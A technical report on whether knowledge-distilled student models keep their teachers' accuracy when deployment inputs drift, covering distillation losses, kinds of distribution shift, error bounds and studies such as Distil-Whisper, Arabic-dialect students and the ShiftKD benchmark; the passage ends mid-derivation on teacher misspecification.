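# Does knowledge distillation hold up when inputs drift? Deployment reliability and the case for distribution-robust methods

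## What distillation is, how it is tested and how inputs drift

Knowledge distillation trains a small machine-learning model (the student) to imitate a larger and usually more accurate one (the teacher). Engineers first train the teacher, then run it on a collection of inputs, called the transfer data, and train the student to reproduce its outputs. They deploy the student in the product. They usually test it on examples much like the transfer data, so a good score does not show how well it will do on the inputs that real users send.

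Models are distilled mostly to make them cheaper to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), who named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, noted that training can take a huge amount of computation and need not happen in real time, while a model that serves many users must be quick and use little computation. Small devices have tighter limits, including processing, storage and battery life, according to *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026). Apple's system-wide Dictation, for example, uses a distilled audio encoder that runs entirely on the device and turns a sound wave into something a language model can read. *Compressing Streaming Neural Audio Encoders via Latent-Space Distillation* (2026) explains that the encoder must share a fixed amount of memory and computation with the language model. That language model has 20 billion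 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Apple keeps the full set in flash storage and activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time, so little memory and computation can be spared for the encoder.

### Soft labels and the distillation loss

Take a model that sorts images into classes. For each image the network computes one score per class, a logit, and a function known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Distillation adds a temperature T to this step. With z_i as the logit of class i, the probability of that class is

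p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A higher T flattens the distribution, which raises the small probabilities relative to the large one.

Hinton and colleagues illustrate the point of doing this with a picture of a BMW. A good model will hardly ever mistake it for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times likelier than mistaking it for a carrot. Suppose the teacher's logits for the three classes are 9, 4 and 0 (invented numbers):

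| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher at T = 1 | 0.9932 | 0.0067 | 0.0001 |
| Teacher at T = 4 | 0.718 | 0.206 | 0.076 |

The human label is a hard label, which gives only the correct class. The teacher's probabilities are soft labels, which also show that this car looks more like a truck than like a vegetable. At T = 1, the probabilities for the wrong classes are so close to zero that they barely affect training, but at T = 4 they are large enough to matter.

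The standard loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is a weighted sum of two parts:

loss = (1 − λ) · CE(label, student at T = 1) + λ · T² · KL(teacher at T ‖ student at T)

CE is the cross-entropy with the label, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i), where p_i are the teacher's softened probabilities and q_i the student's. It is zero when the two match exactly and positive otherwise. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the teacher's predictions and the labels. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results when the labels had considerably less weight. Raising the temperature shrinks the training signal from the soft labels roughly in proportion to 1/T², so multiplying by T² keeps the balance between the two parts steady when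 the temperature changes.

Suppose a student gives the BMW the same probability as the teacher does but swaps the other two, giving the carrot 0.206 and the garbage truck 0.076. Its cross-entropy with the label doesn't change, because that part of the loss depends only on the probability of the correct class. Its divergence from the teacher rises from 0 to 0.13, so the teacher's part of the loss pushes the student to rank the truck above the carrot again.

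Distillation has many variants, some of which also train the student to match the teacher's internal layers. A language model makes this kind of classification at every step, with each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) as a class. Engineers can therefore train the student to match the teacher's probabilities token by token, or they can train it on text that the teacher wrote. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) describes both methods and cites the Qwen models and DeepSeek-R1 as industrial examples of one model supervising another.

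The teacher's part of the loss needs no human labels, so the transfer data can include anything the teacher can process. Training minimizes the average loss over the transfer data, which doesn't directly constrain the student anywhere else. The usual theory has the same limit. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines the problem as learning from examples drawn from one unknown distribution and doing well on that same distribution.

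### Three ways for inputs to drift

A matched benchmark is a test set from the same distribution as the transfer data. The easiest way to get one is to collect examples, shuffle them, and hold some back from training. The deployment distribution is the distribution of inputs the student receives in use. Drift, or distribution shift, is any difference between the deployment distribution and the distribution of the transfer data. It can be present on the day of release and need not develop over time.

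*Diversity shift* introduces features that were absent from training. For example, an app that learned to recognize dogs from photographs may be given a cartoon dog, where the drawing style is the new feature.

In *correlation shift*, the features stay the same but their relationship to the labels changes. For example, a spam filter is trained on one company's mail, where most messages containing the word "invoice" are spam, so it learns to treat the word as a sign of spam. An accounting firm then installs the filter, but most of the firm's messages containing the word are genuine.

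*Subgroup shift* changes only the proportions of known groups or classes. Suppose a dictation system transcribes 97% of phrases correctly for speakers with a common accent and 80% for speakers with a rarer one, who make up 5% of the test recordings. Overall accuracy is about 96%. If the system launches in a region where 60% of speakers have the rarer accent, overall accuracy drops to about 87%, although its accuracy for each group has not changed.

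The names diversity shift and correlation shift come from Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, who also made them measurable. They split the features of an input into those that determine the label and those that do not. An airplane is an airplane whatever its color, and whether it is on the ground or in the air. Write z for a feature that does not determine the label, y for a label, p for probabilities in training and q for probabilities in use. Then

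diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features that occur in only one of the two places

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz, over features that occur in both

Diversity shift and correlation shift both range from 0 to 1. If training contains only photographs and 30% of the pictures in use are cartoons, the diversity shift is 0.15. If all the pictures in use are cartoons, it is 1. Correlation shift can be illustrated with handwritten digits labeled low or high, half of them red and half green in both training and use. If 90% of red digits are low and 90% of green digits are high in training, but 90% of red digits are high and 90% of green digits are low in use, the correlation shift is 0.8. A student that relied on color alone would then be wrong 90% of the time.

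Ye and colleagues assume that label proportions stay fixed, and note that reweighting the examples can make a dataset fit that assumption. This is reasonable for their purpose, but someone who deploys a student often cannot know the new proportions in advance, so this report treats changes in label proportions as a separate category. The boundaries between categories are not sharp. If a group has no examples in the transfer data, a subgroup shift becomes a diversity shift, and the accounting firm probably receives a different share of spam as well as different invoices.

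In *ShiftKD*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) apply the two measures to distillation and explain that the usual loss relies on training and test data having the same distribution, which they may not have in deployment. During training, a student language model typically continues passages from the data or from the teacher, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes. As Fang and colleagues point out, this is already a mismatch between training and use, and it arises even if users' requests never change.

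### Four things to measure

Accuracy is the share of inputs the model gets right, and error is the rest. Most people mean accuracy when they say "performance", but because it is an average, it can hide large differences in how well the model does on different kinds of input.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group, class or domain where the model does worst. For the dictation system it is 80%, whatever the mix of speakers. As long as accuracy within each group holds steady, overall accuracy cannot fall below this figure, however the proportions change. It can still fall below it if the inputs include an unlisted group, or if a group meets new conditions, such as a noisy street.

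Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's, whether or not either is right. The simplest measure is the share of inputs on which both give the same top answer; a finer one averages the divergence between their full sets of probabilities. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) warn that agreement figures are easy to misread. If three independently trained models have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%, the 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of inputs, while the 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%, even though none was distilled from another. Accurate models agree with each other because they are both right on most inputs. Stanton and colleagues therefore suggest distilling another student by the same procedure from a separately trained teacher, as a control, and checking whether it agrees with the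 original teacher just as often.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. A common summary is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers with similar confidence. A student can be right 90% of the time and still have 99% confidence in every answer. If a clinic sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor, the doctor would never see that student's mistakes.

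### Splitting the student's error in two

Accuracy and fidelity fit together in a simple way. Suppose the student gets an input wrong. Either the teacher got it wrong too, or the teacher got it right, in which case the two gave different answers. There is no other possibility. So on any distribution of inputs,

student's error ≤ teacher's error + rate of disagreement

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *K2P*, a paper on distilling a teacher's knowledge into written instructions. *Knowledge Distillation Under Ideal Joint Classifier Assumption* (2023) gives a related bound, which is the teacher's error plus two terms for the difference between the models. The argument doesn't depend on how either model was trained. It also works with the teacher and student swapped, so the student's error is at least the teacher's error minus the rate of disagreement.

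The catch is that all three quantities have to come from the same distribution. A matched benchmark supplies them for matched inputs only. Here is how the two cases might look, again with invented numbers:

| Out of 1,000 inputs | Matched benchmark | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher wrong | 40 | 120 |
| Teacher and student disagree | 30 | 180 |
| Most errors the student can make | 70 | 300 |
| Errors the student does make | 53 | 235 |

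The last row depends on which model is wrong when the two disagree. On the benchmark, say the student alone is wrong in 20 of the 30 disagreements, the teacher alone is wrong in 7, and both are wrong but give different answers in 3. The student then makes 40 + 20 − 7 = 53 errors. In use, if the corresponding counts are 140, 25 and 15, it makes 120 + 140 − 25 = 235. The student looks almost as good as its teacher on the benchmark, at 5.3% error against 4%, but in use its error is nearly twice the teacher's, a gap that the benchmark results did not show.

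The split is useful because reducing each term requires a different fix. Suppose drift leaves a teacher wrong on 22% of inputs while the student disagrees with it on only 3%. Training the student to imitate the teacher more closely would then barely help, since it already copies the teacher's mistakes. Now suppose the teacher is wrong on 5% and the student disagrees with it on 20%. The teacher's outputs are mostly right, but the student has failed to learn them. The ceiling on the student's error rate is 25% in both cases. Fang and colleagues make much the same distinction between a teacher that becomes less reliable on shifted inputs and a student too limited to learn what the teacher provides.

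During deployment, disagreement between the teacher and student is easier to measure than the teacher's error because it requires only running both models on the same inputs and counting how often their outputs differ. Measuring the teacher's error requires labels, and a low disagreement rate is not a substitute because both models can make the same mistake. Any guarantee about disagreement before release requires a further assumption about how far the deployment distribution can differ from the transfer data.

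People who work on distillation disagree about which of these quantities to worry about and when to act. Some think a good teacher and broad transfer data are enough, because a student that has matched the teacher on varied inputs will keep matching it on new ones. Others are more skeptical and hold a view similar to Wang's (2026) in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, that benchmark scores carry over from teacher to student but robustness may not. A third group thinks the training objective must target the worst case, as in *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022), instead of the average over the transfer data. A fourth doesn't rely on any training method and wants the operator to check the student in use and update it when the inputs change.

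## The view that a good teacher and broad transfer data are enough

The oldest results in the field support relying on a good teacher and plenty of varied transfer data. Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil developed the method in 2006 and called it model compression, nine years before it became known as distillation. Their teachers were ensembles, large groups of models whose answers they combined. They ran unlabeled data through an ensemble, recorded its scores and trained one small neural network to reproduce them. When they didn't have enough real data, they generated synthetic examples. Ba and Caruana later reported in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that these small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

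A student that copied its teacher perfectly would make "exactly the same predictions and mistakes", as Ba and Caruana put it, so anyone who trusted the teacher on some kind of input could trust the student there too. If a gap remains, it is natural to suspect a shortage of data. In one of Ba and Caruana's experiments, a shallow network trained on human labels got 23.6% of speech sounds wrong in a standard test, and the same network got 20.0% wrong after distillation. Its teacher, an ensemble of nine deep networks, got 18.5% wrong. Ba and Caruana attributed the remaining gap to having no unlabeled recordings to add.

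### Generalizing like the teacher

Hinton and colleagues made the bolder claim that a small model can learn to generalize in the same way as a large one. Their first evidence came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The teacher made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when trained on labels alone and 74 when it also learned from the teacher's soft labels. The teacher had trained on images shifted by up to two pixels. The student trained only on unshifted images, but Hinton and colleagues think it still gained some of the benefit.

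The researchers then removed every 3 from the transfer data. This created a simple diversity shift for the student, because the test set contained 1,010 examples of a digit missing from its training data. The student still classified 877 of them correctly. The teacher's soft labels for some of the 2s include a small probability of "3", which carries information about what a 3 looks like. Most of the remaining errors came from the student predicting "3" too rarely. When the researchers added 3.5 to its logit for that class, it classified 996 correctly, or 98.6%.

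But they chose 3.5 because it gave the best results on the test set, and an engineer with no labeled 3s could not have chosen it that way. The effect also weakens as the transfer data get narrower. A student trained only on 7s and 8s misclassified 47.3% of the test digits, and 13.2% after a similar correction. In every case the teacher had trained on all ten digits, so the drift affected only the student.

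### Why soft labels help on matched data

Surprisingly, a teacher's guesses can be better training targets than correct labels. *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) explains this in terms of variance. Many inputs have no single certain label. Suppose that 70% of the animals that look like the one in a blurry photo are huskies and 30% are wolves, and that the student currently gives "husky" a probability of 0.9 and "wolf" 0.1. Its cross-entropy loss is 0.105 if the label is "husky" and 2.303 if it is "wolf". The training set contains the photo once, with one label, so chance determines which loss enters the average. With targets from a teacher that knew the true probabilities, the loss would be 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.764 whichever label the photo had received.

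In general, let f be the student, p\*(x) the true class probabilities for input x, and ℓ(f(x)) the list of losses the student would incur under each possible label. With N examples there are two ways to estimate the student's expected loss:

with labels: (1/N) Σ ℓ(y_n, f(x_n))

with a perfect teacher: (1/N) Σ p\*(x_n) · ℓ(f(x_n))

Both are correct on average. Menon and colleagues prove that the second never has the higher variance, and the difference between the two variances is

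(1/N) · E_x[ Var(loss | x) ]

which is the noise that comes from the luck of the label. Less noise in the objective means that a student that does well on the training sample is likelier to do well on fresh examples from the same source. The advantage shrinks as N grows, and it disappears if every input has one certain label. Menon and colleagues saw the first effect when they trained simple classifiers on artificial data with known probabilities: the perfect teacher helped noticeably with few examples, and labels caught up as the sample grew.

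Real teachers only estimate p\*. For a teacher with probabilities p_t, Menon and colleagues bound the expected squared gap between the distillation loss and the student's true expected loss by

(1/N) · Var[ p_t(x) · ℓ(f(x)) ] + O( E‖p_t(x) − p\*(x)‖ )²

More transfer data shrinks the first term but not the second, so an engineer can't make up for a teacher's bad probabilities by running it on more inputs. The most accurate teacher also doesn't always produce the best student. Menon and colleagues trained image classifiers from 8 to 56 layers deep and distilled each into an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student.

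Like the usual theory of distillation, the argument covers only inputs from the same distribution as the transfer data.

### Function matching

In *Knowledge distillation*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) make probably the best argument for expecting more than that. They treat the teacher and student as mathematical functions, and training as an attempt to make them agree at as many points as possible. An input then doesn't need a sensible label, or even to look like a real photograph, because the student can copy whatever the teacher outputs for it.

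The recipe Beyer and colleagues use follows from this idea. They run the teacher on exactly the crop of the image that the student sees. Engineers often save computation by running the teacher once per image and storing its output, but a random crop shown to the student may then cut off a dog that the stored output still describes. Beyer and colleagues also blend pairs of images in random proportions, a technique called mixup, to create inputs that lie between the real ones. They train for a very long time, up to a million passes through the smaller datasets, without overfitting.

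Their teacher for ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, was 83.0% accurate. The student, which needs about a tenth of the computation, reached these accuracies:

| Passes through the data | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| 300 | 80.30% |
| 1,200 | 81.54% |
| 4,800 | 82.18% |
| 9,600 | 82.31% |

The best published result for that student architecture had been 80.7%. When trained on stored teacher outputs, the student began to overfit after 600 passes. Training on labels with the same long schedule and heavy augmentation gave much worse results, so the teacher did contribute to the student's accuracy.

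Beyer and colleagues also tested whether any images can serve as transfer data. They distilled a classifier of 37 cat and dog breeds using only photographs of food. The student identified about 30% of the pets correctly, which is far better than random guessing (under 3%) but too low for a product. Related images worked far better. ImageNet photographs matched or nearly matched the results from pet photographs, though sometimes only after extra-long training. So the transfer data can differ from the inputs in use, as long as the two overlap enough.

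The recipe has not worked in every setting. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) tested long training on language models, where the next token provides a label without annotation. With enough tokens, a student with the best-chosen teacher did no better than the same model trained without a teacher, and with other teachers it did worse. Beyer and colleagues measured accuracy on matched test sets, not fidelity to the teacher, and Stanton and colleagues found that students often fail to match their teachers.

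### Distil-Whisper

The main deployed example is Distil-Whisper (Gandhi, von Platen and Rush, 2023), a distilled version of OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper. OpenAI trained Whisper, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. The student is about half the size and 5.8 times faster. Gandhi and colleagues say they relied on varied data to keep it robust, and they used no augmentation.

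Whisper has an encoder, which turns sound into an internal representation, and a decoder, which turns that into text. Gandhi and colleagues copied the whole encoder into the student and froze it. They kept only the first and last of the decoder's 32 layers and trained those two. Their transfer data were more than 21,000 hours of speech from nine public collections, including audiobooks, phone calls, meetings and parliamentary debates. Whisper transcribed all of it, and the student trained on the loss

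0.8 · KL(teacher ‖ student) + 1.0 · CE(teacher's transcript, student)

Gandhi and colleagues used human transcripts only to filter the training data. They compared Whisper's output with the human transcript and discarded every recording with a word error rate (wrong, missing and invented words divided by words actually spoken) above 10%, which removed about 45% of the data. In short trial runs, a much looser filter that discarded only the worst 6% cut the student's error on held-out collections of unfamiliar speech from 9.1% to 7.5%, and stricter filters barely improved on that.

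The final word error rates were:

| Test speech | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 11 matched test sets, average | 13.9% | 12.8% |
| 4 held-out collections, average | 9.1% | 10.1% |
| CHiME-4 (news read aloud in noisy places) | 11.8% | 14.0% |
| Earnings-22 (company earnings calls) | 16.6% | 16.9% |
| FLEURS (Wikipedia sentences read aloud) | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| SPGISpeech (company earnings calls) | 3.8% | 3.3% |

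Gandhi and colleagues describe the student as within one percentage point of its teacher on out-of-distribution speech. That is true on average, and the gap would be acceptable for many products. But the student does better than its teacher on the matched test sets and worse on the held-out ones, with about 50% more errors on FLEURS.

Drift may not be the whole reason. The student also trails on four of the matched sets, all of them read or formal speech (Common Voice, two LibriSpeech sets and European Parliament speeches), and FLEURS and CHiME-4 are read speech too. Common Voice, like FLEURS, comes from people reading Wikipedia aloud, so the student had plenty of that kind of material in training.

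More data of the same sort wouldn't have fixed it. In short training runs, held-out error fell from 13.8% with 435 hours of audio to 7.4% with about 14,000, and then stayed at 7.4% with all of it. The teacher's figure was 5.3%. Restoring decoder layers, on the other hand, closed nearly the whole gap:

| Decoder layers | Matched sets | Held-out sets |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (teacher) | 12.8% | 5.3% |
| 16 | 11.3% | 5.4% |
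| 8 | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 12.0% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 12.6% | 7.4% |

Someone who looked only at the matched column would conclude that even the two-layer student was a slight improvement on Whisper.

Gandhi and colleagues also mixed pub noise into clean audiobook recordings, and in heavy noise the student's error rate came close to the teacher's. They attribute this to the shared encoder. Because the student got this robustness from copied weights, the result is weak evidence for what imitation alone can pass on.

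On long recordings, the student (11.6%) and the teacher (11.7%) performed about equally. The student added less text that wasn't spoken but transcribed more words incorrectly. Both figures come from a fast method that splits the audio into overlapping chunks, but the teacher did better, at 10.4%, with its original, slower method.

### The same recipe on Arabic dialects

Outsiders know little about Whisper's training data, so the teacher may have been trained on a dataset that is new to the student. Waheed, Kadaoui and Abdul-Mageed (2024), in *To Distill or Not to Distill?*, raised this problem and built a test set to avoid it. Native speakers transcribed about 13 hours of local television series in Algerian, Jordanian, Palestinian, Emirati and Yemeni Arabic. No model had been trained on these recordings. The dialects differ from Modern Standard Arabic, the language of news and official documents,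 in vocabulary, pronunciation and grammar.

Waheed and colleagues distilled Whisper into seven students with the loss from Distil-Whisper. Their transfer data came from seven existing Arabic collections, and for their main results they discarded a recording only if the teacher's word error rate on it exceeded 80%. The table gives word error rates for the teacher, a student about half its size and the best student. The FLEURS recordings are in Standard Arabic, and the Moroccan recordings come from an existing benchmark.

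| | Teacher (1.5 billion parameters) | Student (0.8 billion, 100 hours) | Student (1.1 billion, 500 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS | 11.4% | 18.8% | 11.1% |
| Jordanian | 42.3% | 50.4% | 41.6% |
| Palestinian | 51.1% | 61.0% | 51.4% |
| Emirati | 63.8% | 64.6% | 53.5% |
| Yemeni | 77.3% | 72.7% | 63.5% |
| Moroccan | 99.2% | 82.4% | 76.6% |
| Algerian | 106.4% | 83.0% | 74.6% |
| Average of all ten test sets | 55.1% | 53.2% | 45.0% |

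The best student beats its teacher by ten points on average. It also beats SeamlessM4T, a Meta model twice its size, which averaged 47.0%. This is the strongest evidence for the view on unseen speech.

The average can mislead, though. The smaller student also beats the teacher on average, but it does much worse on Jordanian and Palestinian, the two new dialects that the teacher handles best. It gains on Yemeni, Moroccan and Algerian, where the teacher was close to useless. Invented words count as errors, so the error rate can exceed 100%, and a student can gain a lot just by inventing fewer words. Waheed and colleagues found some sign of this when they examined transcripts with more than 75% of the characters wrong. One student produced 108 of these, mostly ordinary mishearings, while a smaller version of Whisper produced 635, many of them hallucinations or gibberish.

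A student that does so much better than its teacher isn't copying it faithfully. The filter may explain part of the improvement, because it removed about 28% of the examples and so kept the teacher's worst outputs out of the student's training data. It can't explain all of it, since students trained without any filter also beat the original Whisper. The filter doesn't need human transcripts either. In a follow-up, *uDistil-Whisper* (2024), students trained with a label-free filter beat the teacher by 5 to 7 points. Specializing a general model in one language probably helps as well.

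No system handled Algerian or Moroccan speech well. The best student model had error rates of about 75% on both, and Amazon's commercial service reached 83.6% on Algerian. The same students did far better on Jordanian television, so the music and laugh tracks that perhaps make television drama harder than everyday speech don't seem to fully explain these errors.

### Newer students and a bank's test

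Distil-Whisper has since moved toward function matching. According to Hugging Face's *Distil-Whisper* model page, distil-large-v3.5 was trained on 98,000 hours of audio with a "patient" teacher, a longer schedule and aggressive augmentation. Its word error rate on short held-out recordings is 7.08%, against 7.53% for the previous version and 7.30% for Turbo, a fast version of Whisper with a shortened decoder. On long recordings its error rate is 11.39%, down from 11.6% for the previous version, but Turbo's is lower at 10.25%.

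*Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test closer to real use. The researchers, who work at the British bank NatWest, recorded 90 people asking a voice assistant about their spending, then played the recordings through simulated noise, echo, competing voices and phone lines. Averaged over all conditions, Distil-Whisper got 17.4% of words wrong and Turbo 16.7%. Distil-Whisper was slightly better for southern English speakers and worse for the other three accent groups. The test didn't include the full-size Whisper, so the results don't show how much robustness the student lost. Conditions mattered much more than the choice between these two models. The average error across all systems rose from 6.0% on clean audio to 28.6% in the hardest simulated environments.

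Haq and colleagues trace the robustness gap to training data more than to architecture, which supports the case for broad data. Further training a small streaming model on British-accented financial queries with phone-line noise cut its error from 18.2% to 16.1% and narrowed the gap between its best and worst accent groups from 2.3 points to 1.5. But they chose those recordings because they knew who would be calling and about what.

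### What the view has to assume

The student's error is at most the teacher's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. This limit also applies to word errors if we count the edits that turn one transcript into another. To promise good results in deployment, engineers have to assume that both terms stay small on the deployment distribution.

For the first term, the teacher must be right on the inputs users send. Whisper is a good teacher for English and Standard Arabic but a very poor one for Algerian Arabic. A student that closely imitated Whisper on Algerian Arabic would also perform very poorly, however many hours of Algerian speech it was trained on.

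The transfer data must also cover those inputs. The food photograph results show that even a very long training run can't make up for the wrong kind of data. A list of domains is also a poor guide to coverage. The list for Waheed and colleagues' students included Arabic, but Moroccan and Algerian speakers benefited little.

Even good coverage helps only if the student is large enough to use it, and Distil-Whisper's two-layer decoder apparently wasn't. Engineers can test all of this directly if they can record real requests before release and have a sample labeled. Without such recordings, relying on broad transfer data means assuming that the inputs in use will resemble something in the collection.

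## The view that benchmark scores carry over but robustness does not

Skeptics such as Wang think a student can do well on its benchmark and still have lost much of its teacher's reliability on unfamiliar inputs. Distil-Whisper showed this pattern on a small scale.

A student could score well on benchmarks but fail under drift for several reasons. The teacher may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but has no lasting connection to it, such as the background of a photo. The student then copies the shortcut, which works on nearly all the transfer data. The student may also get worse at rare or difficult cases, because they hardly affect the average loss. Or it may still rank inputs correctly after drift, but its cutoff for answering "yes" may be too high or too low.

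A direct test needs four scores: the teacher's and the student's, each on matched and shifted inputs. Suppose the teacher falls from 95% to 85% and the student from 94% to 75%. The student has clearly lost robustness. But if we know only the shifted scores, 85% and 75%, the student may just be a worse model everywhere. Two detailed studies, one on everyday images and one on cancer cells, leave out the matched scores.

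### Photographs, drawings and colored digits

For the ShiftKD benchmark, Zhang and colleagues compared more than 30 methods under drift. The methods include changes to the data and to the distillation algorithm. Their main teacher was a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, and the student was the 18-layer ResNet-18.

Three of the five datasets involve diversity shift, where models train on some styles of image and are tested on a different one. PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. OfficeHome has 65 categories in four styles, and DomainNet has 345 categories in six. The other two involve correlation shift. In CelebA-Blond, the task is to tell men from women, and blond hair is correlated with gender in training but not in the test. In ColorMNIST, the same is true of colors and digits.

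| Accuracy after drift | Student, labels only | Student, plain distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 76.0% | 81.1% | 82.6% |
| OfficeHome | 63.5% | 65.4% | 70.7% |
| DomainNet | 34.4% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| CelebA-Blond | 83.9% | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| ColorMNIST | 11.0% | 12.9% | 11.9% |
| Average | 53.8% | 56.3% | 57.8% |

Plain distillation helped on every dataset and closed about 60% of the average gap between student and teacher, so some of what a student gains from its teacher survives drift. The gain depends on the student. Across six architectures tested on PACS, the effect ranged from a gain of 5.1 points for ResNet-18 to a loss of 0.7 points for the smallest network, which did 7.1 points worse on sketches.

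Zhang and colleagues tried 15 more complex transfer algorithms, and none beat the plain method's average of 56.3%. Two tied with it and 13 did worse. Three of those 13, including FitNet, which trains the student to match the teacher's intermediate layers, did worse than using no teacher. A further experiment on PACS suggests why. Matching any of the teacher's first three blocks of layers cut the student's accuracy from 81.1% to between 71.7% and 75.7%, while matching the last block raised it to 82.1%. Early layers respond to textures and edges, which change between a photograph and a sketch.

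Using a stronger teacher didn't solve the problem either. A larger network scored 83.3% on PACS, slightly above the ResNet-50, but its student reached only 78.8% with plain distillation.

Some ordinary training choices mattered far more than any of this. When the student started from random weights instead of weights pretrained on ImageNet, its accuracy on PACS fell from 81.1% to 38.2%. Switching to Adam, a popular optimizer, lowered it from 81.1% to 61.6%. Much of the student's ability to handle a new drawing style apparently came from the broad pretraining, which supports the case for varied data.

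Changes to the transfer data had modest effects:

| Change | Average accuracy | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain distillation) | 56.3% | 12.9% |
| AutoAugment (searched mix of distortions) | 57.3% | 13.7% |
| RandAugment (simpler version) | 57.3% | 13.7% |
| Mixup (blended pairs of images) | 56.5% | 11.7% |
| CutMix (patches pasted between images) | 55.8% | 11.8% |
| Random noise added | 45.0% | 10.4% |
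| Random quarter of the data removed | 56.0% | 14.0% |
| Quarter removed by GraNd, an importance score | 55.7% | 14.7% |

With AutoAugment, the student reached 83.6% on PACS, a point above its teacher. Mixup, which worked well for Beyer and colleagues on matched data, gave almost no average improvement here. Removing data slightly reduced overall performance but gave the best results on ColorMNIST, which were still under 15%.

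Zhang and colleagues don't report matched scores for these models, so we can't tell how far the teacher's accuracy fell or whether the student's fell further. The teacher's 38.8% on DomainNet doesn't necessarily reflect a large drop, because telling 345 categories apart is hard in any style. The results do show low accuracy under drift, with the student somewhat behind its teacher.

### What a score of 12% means

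ColorMNIST has two classes, so a model that couldn't recognize digits and guessed at random would be right about half the time. A model that scores 12% must be relying on a feature that usually indicates the wrong class.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced the dataset. Digits from 0 to 4 form one class and digits from 5 to 9 the other, but a random 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong. A model that classifies shapes perfectly therefore matches the label only 75% of the time, which *Fishr* (2021) also gives as the ceiling for a model that ignores color. Each digit also has one of two colors, which agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test set.

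| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Go by color | 85% | 10% |
| Go by shape | 75% | 75% |

Color predicts the label better than shape does in training, so training that minimizes average error favors color. The distilled student's 12.9% is about what a model would score if it used color on 96% of the images and shape on the rest.

The student trained without a teacher scored 11.0%, so it had learned the color shortcut from the labels. Although the teacher also relied on color, ColorMNIST therefore shows only that distillation doesn't remove a shortcut, not that distillation passes one on.

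Zhang and colleagues also tried a teacher trained with invariant risk minimization, which penalizes a model for using features that, like color, predict the label better in one training set than in another. The student's accuracy rose from 10.28% with an ordinary teacher to 11.38% with this one. On OfficeHome, it rose from 64.75% to 64.91%. Adding the same penalty to the student's own training made almost no difference.

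They conclude that the teacher's robustness limits the student's. The experiment can't really establish this, because the "robust" teacher scored only 26.6% on ColorMNIST, against 23.8% for the ordinary teacher, and both teachers still relied mostly on color. Both students scored far below their teachers, close to the 10% that color alone would give, so the labels and transfer data must have pushed them toward color too. The experiment doesn't show how a student would do with a teacher that scored close to 75%.

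Close imitation may even protect a student when the transfer data contains the false correlation. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) covers students that learn one part of a large model's task from images with artificial correlations. Distillation methods differed a lot in how well they worked despite these correlations, and matching the teacher closely, both in its answers and in how it reached them, appeared to be crucial.

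*Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) provides the most direct test of whether students inherit shortcuts. It tracks, over a year, models that classify encrypted internet traffic. Distilled students relied on a visible shortcut no more than a student trained directly on labels did (the estimated difference was −0.032, or slightly less reliance). They inherited some overconfidence from a teacher that relied on a shortcut, but this raised expected calibration error by only 0.0086.

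The researchers used a student trained without a teacher as the baseline, because even its scores correlated more closely with Teacher A's (0.75) than with Teacher B's (0.71). Compared with that baseline, distilled students picked up patterns specific to their own teacher, except at T = 1, the temperature that gave the best accuracy. An engineer who tunes only for accuracy may therefore get a student that has inherited none of its teacher's specific patterns, whether helpful or harmful.

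### When the teacher misses something

Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, work out what happens when a teacher can't represent part of the task. Let t₀(x) be the correct output for input x, t(x) the teacher's output and s(x) the student's. They define

imitation error = ½ E[(t − s)²]

true error = ½ E[(t₀ − s)²]

Writing t₀ − s as (t₀ − t) + (t − s) and squaring gives the difference between the two:

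true error − imitation error = ½ E[(t₀ − t)²] + E[(t₀ − t)(t − s)]

A student that copies its teacher perfectly has t = s, so the last term disappears and its true error is simply the teacher's.

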